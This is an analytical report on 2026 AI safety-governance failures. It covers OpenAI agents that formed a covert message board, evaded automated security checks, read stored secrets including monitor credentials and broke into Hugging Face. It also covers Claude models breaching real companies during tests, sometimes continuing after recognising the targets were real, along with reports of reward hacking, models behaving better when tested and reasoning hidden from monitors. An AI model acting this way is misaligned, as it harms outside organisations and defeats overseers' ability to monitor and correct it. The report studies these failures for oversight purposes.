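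This evidence does not prove that the risk managers caused the better results. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well even without the officer. Risk managers could also be more useful than they look, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong one. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture but cannot fully account for a new chief executive who changes both the risk officer's status and the bank's strategy in the same year. The crisis was also a single event that hit all the banks together, so it provides less evidence than seventy separate tests would.

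The result also may not apply well to AI. A bank's risk manager can use decades of data on which borrowers default, while OpenAI's advisory group has to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. Bad loans reduce the bank's own profits, so a risk manager who objects to them can appeal to shareholders' interests. An AI company's head of safety more often has to ask the company to give up revenue to prevent losses that would fall mainly on other people.

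## How warnings reach, or fail to reach, the people who can act

Even a risk manager with high rank and a veto can act only on what reaches them. Most warnings begin much lower down, when an engineer or a monitoring tool detects something odd. Somebody then has to work out what it means, report it and persuade someone in authority to act.

If a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages (someone sees it, interprets it, reports it and acts on it), it has only a 41% chance of getting through all of them. Repetition helps if warnings fail for unrelated reasons, since at least one of three such warnings would then get through about 79% of the time. But if people misread the first warning because of a belief they all share, they will probably misread the third as well.

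### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, gives the fullest account of these warnings.

The agents were AI models working on training tasks and tests. OpenAI meant to keep most of them off the internet and all of them apart from one another, but they shared a service that supplied software. In May they began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. Late that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI blocked that access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, but agents found other ways to reach the internet during June. In its account, OpenAI does not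 name the team or explain how the team interpreted the messages.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. The staff on call investigated and worked out most of what was happening. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route through the network. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

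The OpenAI employees' reasons are unknown, and Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company had published essentially none of their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the test, ExploitGym, made the behaviour look normal. Its tasks require models to attack computer systems, so a responder who finds agents doing this may conclude that the test is working.

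Late on 4 July, the shared service failed under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved the evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version with the known vulnerabilities fixed came online on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

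The responders treated the outage as a break-in to one service and repaired that service quickly. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The staff on call had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but this knowledge, which could have changed the response, had not reached those leaders.

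The delay may also have made the models worse by giving them more time to develop a habit of exploiting their environment. OpenAI trained the research model that led the attack during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet. It also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment to finish a task, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

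### Discovery and disclosure

OpenAI heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach.

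On 19 July the security tool raised another alert, which staff linked to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised that they might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and disclosed its role on 21 July.

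Containing the models took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. The agents had also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the next warning.

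OpenAI had also received more general warnings. Besides the two employees who wrote to executives about weak monitoring, other staff had questioned the safety of model testing for months, Frenkel and colleagues report. These staff said the company brushed their questions aside or acted too slowly. Some outsiders had similar trouble. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme. The report languished until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. OpenAI replied that it has internal channels for safety concerns and took immediate action on flaws that outside researchers found. The company may well act quickly once a report reaches the right person, but its official programme is not working if researchers need friends at the company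 to get a report addressed.

### Challenger and Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a slower failure of this kind at NASA. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather.

Engineers had first seen hot gas damage such a seal in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, and after analysing the damage they concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety. When the damage recurred, they could compare it with damage they had already accepted, and over several years they came to accept more of it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most people followed the rules, so nobody inside the organisation noticed how far its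 standards had moved. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

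Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, whereas managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

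Feynman also showed how officials can treat a warning as reassurance. On one flight, gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth that would have made it fail, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected the seal to erode at all, so the damage was evidence that something was wrong.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had hit shuttles since the first flight, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Two flights earlier a piece had damaged part of a booster, but NASA kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the pattern behind the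 1986 Challenger disaster had returned despite the reforms that followed it. The Board criticised NASA for making engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

### How far the comparison with OpenAI goes

OpenAI's staff also seem to have required a reason to stop the test, rather than a reason to continue it. On 27 June they knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended, but they let the test continue. No outsider had yet suffered visible harm, just as the early shuttles had come back safely. How problems were classified also mattered in both organisations. NASA's managers classified foam as a maintenance issue, and OpenAI's responders dealt with a broken service when the larger problem was the behaviour of the agents using it. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour did not fit neatly into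 its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits OpenAI's three warnings better than normalisation does. Normalisation, as Vaughan described it, requires a group of people who examine the same anomaly repeatedly and accept a little more each time. OpenAI's warnings came within six weeks, and there is no sign that anyone considered them together. Structural secrecy occurs when large organisations divide work among so many teams that people may not learn what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. If that was the main problem, making sure that one person sees every report about the same agents would do more good than telling OpenAI's staff to take anomalies more seriously.

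OpenAI's problem was also harder than NASA's in one respect. Unlike a rubber seal, the agents could find a way around a repair, and they had a new message board within about a day of the restart. NASA could learn about one design over many flights, whereas an AI company's evidence that a repair worked may be out of date once it trains the next model.

There is also much less evidence about OpenAI. The presidential commission took testimony and published documents, so Vaughan could reconstruct the argument on the eve of the launch almost hour by hour. The public has only OpenAI's short description of the decision on 27 June. The company asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July, after all three warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had cautioned that METR's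 review would not be a full root-cause investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the staff on call had a good reason for their advice.

### Anthropic searches its own records

At Anthropic, nobody saw the warnings until the company searched its test records following OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs of its Claude models, found suspicious transcripts, and halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It identified three incidents the next day and began notifying the organisations involved on 27 July, according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had gone unread for about three months. Two of the victims had not noticed anything either.

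An outside company, Irregular, ran the security tests in which Claude breached three companies. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular had known about the error before the search (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026).

In the most serious incident, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Over four runs, a Claude model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. The model continued after concluding that the system was probably real. In another incident, a research model stopped after recognising that it had broken into a real system. The transcript of that run contained a clear warning, but no person had read it.

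Occasional spot checks would probably not have found these cases. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. Staff who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. For an even chance, they would have had to read about 11%, or more than 15,000 transcripts. A company that runs tests on this scale therefore needs automated searches to pick out transcripts for people to read.

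Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents in all, every one in tests built by the same partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). That small number is reassuring if the search was good at spotting such cases. But searchers find mainly what they already know to look for, and Anthropic started looking only because a competitor had disclosed its own failure. OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to halt its tests within two days, far less time than OpenAI's internal warnings had taken to change OpenAI's own behaviour.

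Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because it had misinformed the models about their surroundings. This fairly describes the cause, but not the runs in which Claude carried on after recognising that a company was real. The label matters because an operational failure goes to the people who configure tests, while a failure of alignment goes to the people who train models, and both groups needed to hear about these runs.

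### Alerts within 30 minutes and a default to pause

OpenAI's August rules require that alerts reach staff within 30 minutes, and that staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. OpenAI also planned a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered, and tools to halt every test of a given kind across the company. It promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

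Applied to the earlier warnings, the rules would have helped with some more than others.

| Warning | What OpenAI did | What the new rules would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees agents on the internet | Blocked the access | The team would have a set route for reporting it; a pause would depend on how OpenAI graded the behaviour |
| 27 June: alert from a security tool | Let the test continue | Staff would have to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real |
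| 5 July: break-in found after an outage | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July | Someone with clear authority would have to approve the restart |
| 19 July: second alert from the tool | Investigated and stopped the tests | Little, except that the pause might come sooner |

In June, a default to pause would have made more difference than a faster alert, because the staff on call had received an alert and understood much of it, but no rule required them to stop. In July, speed mattered more because the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

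False alarms could make the rules fail. Suppose monitors check 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flag one in every thousand. Staff would then get 100 false alarms a day. If a real incident happened once a month, they would dismiss about 3,000 false alarms for each real one. They would soon expect the next alert to be false, and normalisation could begin again inside the system OpenAI built to prevent it. Managers would also have a reason to accept weaker proof that an alert was false, since each pause delays someone's work. OpenAI could limit both problems by recording why staff dismissed each alert and having someone outside the team recheck a sample.

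The first evidence from real use is mixed. OpenAI's long pause in September, after a model got past the new safeguards, shows that the company had become more willing to stop. But Frenkel and colleagues report that a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time, and an alert-and-pause rule does not help with undetected cases.

Drills would provide better evidence. OpenAI could plant realistic misconduct in its training runs and tests without telling the responders, then measure how often they paused the work and how long they took. If they caught all 30 planted cases, OpenAI could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 10% of such cases. To lower that figure to 1%, they would have to catch all of about 300 cases. The result would still cover only the kinds of misconduct that OpenAI had thought to plant.

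OpenAI could also publish the number of alerts, pauses and missed incidents, and the time between the first sign of a problem and the pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score. They consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. By their standard, OpenAI's plan has a measurable limit but still lacks a named person who is accountable for a decision to continue.

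### The UN panel's conclusion

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, assessed the incident in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviewed possible safeguards without recommending any. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, as Anthropic's search had already illustrated.

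Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the models. The three warnings support much of their criticism, since people at OpenAI saw the activity well before the attack and could have halted the tests. The panel did address this side of the incident, finding that monitoring and response had failed along with network isolation and credential handling (quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*).

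The panel's concern about concealment also applies to warnings. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people, and the agents' messages later helped investigators reconstruct what they had done. More capable agents might leave fewer traces. OpenAI's staff could then follow the August rules and still be too late, because the first 30 minutes begin only when a monitor detects something.

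## Staff who disagree, and the protection they have

Even when an alarm works, people have to decide how to respond, and some of their colleagues may think the decision is wrong. An employee who disagrees can object inside the company, write to the board, tell a regulator, speak publicly or resign.

Objecting to a manager is the easiest option for staff, but also the easiest for the company to ignore. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". According to his account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Writing to the board bypasses the managers but may anger them, and the directors may then ask those same managers whether the complaint is right. A regulator can demand answers, but the employee may first have to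 show that the danger fits a legal definition.

Speaking publicly puts more pressure on the company, but American law gives the speaker little protection, and a careless statement can reveal secrets. Employees can resign without permission, but they then lose their access to the evidence and their say in the next decision, and the colleagues who stay are probably less worried than those who left. Any of these choices can be riskier for a foreign employee, whose right to stay in the United States may depend on the job.

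### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7m, most of what he owned.

After the news site Vox reported on the terms that May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about it. The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee with $1.7m at stake could not know that it wouldn't.

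In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using such agreements, create an anonymous way to report concerns and tolerate open criticism. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, whereas many of the risks they feared involved no lawbreaking. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

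The letter and the publicity around the exit terms led to some protection for staff. Former OpenAI employees could criticise the company without risking their shares, and California passed a whistleblower law for AI staff in 2025. But employees still had a duty to keep company secrets, and could still lose their jobs and any unvested shares. The disputes of 2026 were about these remaining risks.

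### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He rejected the argument that a company must hurry because its rivals will, and suggested that governments or companies might need to agree to a temporary ban on making models more capable.

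The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, while staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests. Because he gave up that money, it is harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote Anthropic's technology. He still had a financial interest in the industry, though, because he held shares in OpenAI.

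His post attracted more than 115 million views, but it did not report misconduct. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps in oversight. That is an informed opinion about where the industry is heading, and a regulator could do little with it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. So at least one senior employee felt able to agree with the critic while still working at the company. A junior employee with unvested shares might not feel as safe.

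### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its review of the attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. For months he had also warned colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason for his dismissal.

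Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that he took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers said in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

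The three sent their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's other oversight groups on 8 October. OpenAI said publicly the next day that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement, in which OpenAI also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company evidently thought this was worse than a good-faith mistake, but did not say what the alleged breach was.

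Both sides agree that the researchers had raised safety concerns. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether raising those concerns influenced OpenAI's decision to fire them. Both could be true, since a company may enforce a rule only against employees it finds troublesome. To find out, an independent reviewer would need to see the written rule, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI had treated staff who shared similar material with other outsiders, such as a commercial partner.

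An earlier dismissal was just as hard for outsiders to judge. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal.

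Dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up, even if the company had good grounds for them. Suppose 20 people notice a danger and each has a 10% chance of speaking up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to 33%. These percentages are invented, but they show why OpenAI had reason to explain itself to its staff in more detail than to the public. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be dismissed next.

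Mowshowitz reported that in November all three researchers also criticised the terms on which OpenAI let in outside evaluators, saying those terms made it easy for the company to hide things.

### What staff told Axios

More than two dozen insiders told Axios in November 2026 about models that were hard to control. They also described a debate over whether OpenAI and Anthropic should keep future models for internal use only. According to Daily Sabah, they worried that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its reward and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning behind explanations meant to satisfy human monitors.

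The public record supports some of this. OpenAI has admitted that it sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* noted that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security.

The more alarming claims depend on unnamed sources. Outsiders cannot check how often the unreleased models deceive their monitors, or whether controlling them was "at times, impossible", as International Business Times UK put it. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there is a serious internal dispute, but because they are anonymous, readers cannot tell which of them had seen the test results and which had heard about them from a colleague.

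Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that the public should hear from these employees directly. Testimony to Congress would let lawmakers ask each witness what they had personally seen, but the witnesses would first want to know what protection they had.

### The law in California, Europe and Washington

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some staff who disagree. The European Union relies on its general Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act's rules. The US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in November 2026.

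| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, but only certain safety staff when the danger breaks no law | Staff, former staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, security gaps, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger |
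| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal costs | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

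SB 53 defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn in damage. When an employee reports a danger on that scale that breaks no law, SB 53 protects them only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this category as ambiguous. It might not cover a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, and the law does not protect public posts either way. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

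The law's rules for internal reporting are stronger. Large developers must let these safety staff report anonymously and must update them every month on what the company has done. Officers and directors receive a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A director or officer accused in a report does not have to receive it, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. Such a system could let OpenAI's directors learn of a repeated complaint without depending on the chief executive.

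SB 53 would probably not settle the October dispute. If Korbak counts as safety staff, the law protects his warnings to managers, provided they concerned a danger on the required scale. It does not protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him concerns his communication with METR, but he suspects the reason was his warnings to managers. A court would have to decide which one led to the dismissal.

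The EU directive is broader in some ways. If whistleblowers report a breach and then suffer for it, the employer must prove that it had other good reasons for its actions. They may also go public if official channels have failed or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. The directive has covered AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs its own reporting channel. However, the directive does not protect people who report a danger that breaks no EU rule. An engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but would struggle to get a European court to restore their job in the US.

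The federal bill would extend protection to many more Americans. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), employees could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue the company before a jury. No contract could force them into private arbitration instead. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress is much more likely to pass.

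Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to fix a weakness in the bill's wording. When a danger breaks no law, an employee is protected only if they reasonably believe that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. For example, OpenAI blocked its agents' internet access in May 2026, and the agents found other routes in June. If an employee had complained then, the company could have argued that blocking the access was an appropriate response. Removing the wording about the company's response would let the court focus on the danger.

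The bill also does not say whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If the company dismissed such an engineer, who then won in court a year later, doubling the salary alone would yield about $557,000, which only replaces what the engineer would have earned that year. If back pay includes equity, the award would be about $1.1m. Gitau and colleagues also want protection for employees whose visas depend on the company, and for outside evaluators, who work for their own organisations and so probably fall outside the bill. They work for or with groups that campaign for whistleblowers, but the bill's text supports their criticisms.

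### Research on who speaks up

Companies and regulators can easily misread the number of complaints. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared medication errors in eight hospital units with nurses' views of their teams. Units with better-led teams had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected them to make fewer errors. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling safer admitting mistakes. A second researcher, who interviewed staff without knowing the results, also found that the units differed in how openly people discussed errors. Eight units are a small sample, and nobody could count the undetected errors.

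If the same holds at AI companies, a board that receives no complaints in its quarterly summary should ask whether staff are afraid to make them. Likewise, a rise in complaints after a reform may mean that staff have become less afraid to complain. The board could check by having an outside firm survey staff anonymously about concerns they had not reported.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees find things that auditors and regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that, as a result, they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

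Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The federal AI bill offers no rewards, and the healthcare model would be hard to copy because a dangerous training run that has not yet hurt anyone leaves no money to recover, as fraud does. A share of fines would currently be too small to matter much. If California paid 30% of its maximum $1m fine, the employee would get $300,000, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Protecting AI employees' equity would probably help them more than a reward of that size.

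### Secrets, and a safer way to warn

Companies have legitimate reasons to control what employees tell outsiders. AI staff may know how to get past a model's filters, where the company's network is weak or how to steal the model. An employee who decides alone what is safe to share may misjudge it, and a rival or a hostile government may benefit. A company that expects leaks may also tell fewer employees about its problems, which would make it harder for staff to connect warnings like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

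Most warnings, however, can be given without revealing many secrets. An employee can report that monitors do not cover a certain kind of training without explaining how an agent could exploit the gap. American trade secret law already lets people disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, or disclosures to evaluators and journalists.

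A better channel would begin with an anonymous report to someone who does not run the project, such as a director, with a deadline for a reply. Before reporting, an employee unsure whether a concern is serious could ask an independent expert. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, already offers this through its Third Opinion service, where people can ask questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. If the company did not respond adequately, the employee could take the evidence to a regulator equipped to store it securely. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public warning only if these routes had failed or looked futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They would never protect the release of classified information.

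Staff who work with evaluators need a written list of what they may share and a named person who can quickly answer questions about it. The company could also be required to show its evidence to a reviewer outside management before dismissing anyone who had raised a safety concern in the previous 90 days. The 90-day period comes from a California law under which courts presume that a dismissal so soon after a protected complaint is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. If OpenAI's case against the three researchers was sound, such a reviewer could have confirmed it without publishing any secrets.

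## Outside evaluators, and what access, pay and publication rights do to their findings

People outside a company can criticise it without fear of being fired, but they see only what the company shows them. They may need its permission to publish, and they usually hope it will invite them back. These pressures affect external evaluators, the outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety claims. They also affect embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to its systems and people.

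### Testing, reviewing and checking

In June 2026, METR tested what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited step-by-step reasoning, all through the kind of connection that outside programmers use. Such a test requires little contact with the company's staff, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve what METR published.

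Reviewing a company's safety argument is a different task, in which the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The evaluator needs to see the unpublished evidence as well as the report. The argument can be poor, for instance because the tests were too easy, even if the model is harmless.

An evaluator can also check whether a company keeps its own rules, for example whether staff set the passing score before they saw the results, or whether monitors covered every training run. The evaluator needs dated records, internal messages and conversations with employees, who know where the records are misleading. Before the embedded programmes of autumn 2026, companies mainly invited outsiders to test models and look for gaps in safeguards, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A company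 can truthfully say that independent experts examined its model even if none of them checked whether the company followed its safety framework.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low and thought Anthropic had, on balance, good reasons for what it removed from the public version. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful aims by a kind of instinct that Anthropic's evaluations would not expose.

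The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps in the argument weak. It worried that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested and behaved better. It had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, so they might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

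METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the danger that AI could take over research and development, including AI research, and so bring about dangerous advances very quickly. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of such a catastrophe. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

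The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero.

Five of the 16 did not tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said so. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more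 risk, so its follow-up could only reduce the number of worried employees.

METR also criticized the survey's wording. The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether stronger safeguards were necessary, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had shown that software developers are bad at judging AI's effect on their work. The argument also had a gap, because if AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously before anyone had automated the whole job.

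METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The additional evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. If we judge the decision by what was known at the time, the review counts against Anthropic's reasoning, even though METR shared its conclusion.

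METR expected Anthropic to make two small corrections, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR published an updated review that dropped those two complaints but kept the ones about the survey's design, since editing the report could not fix a finished survey.

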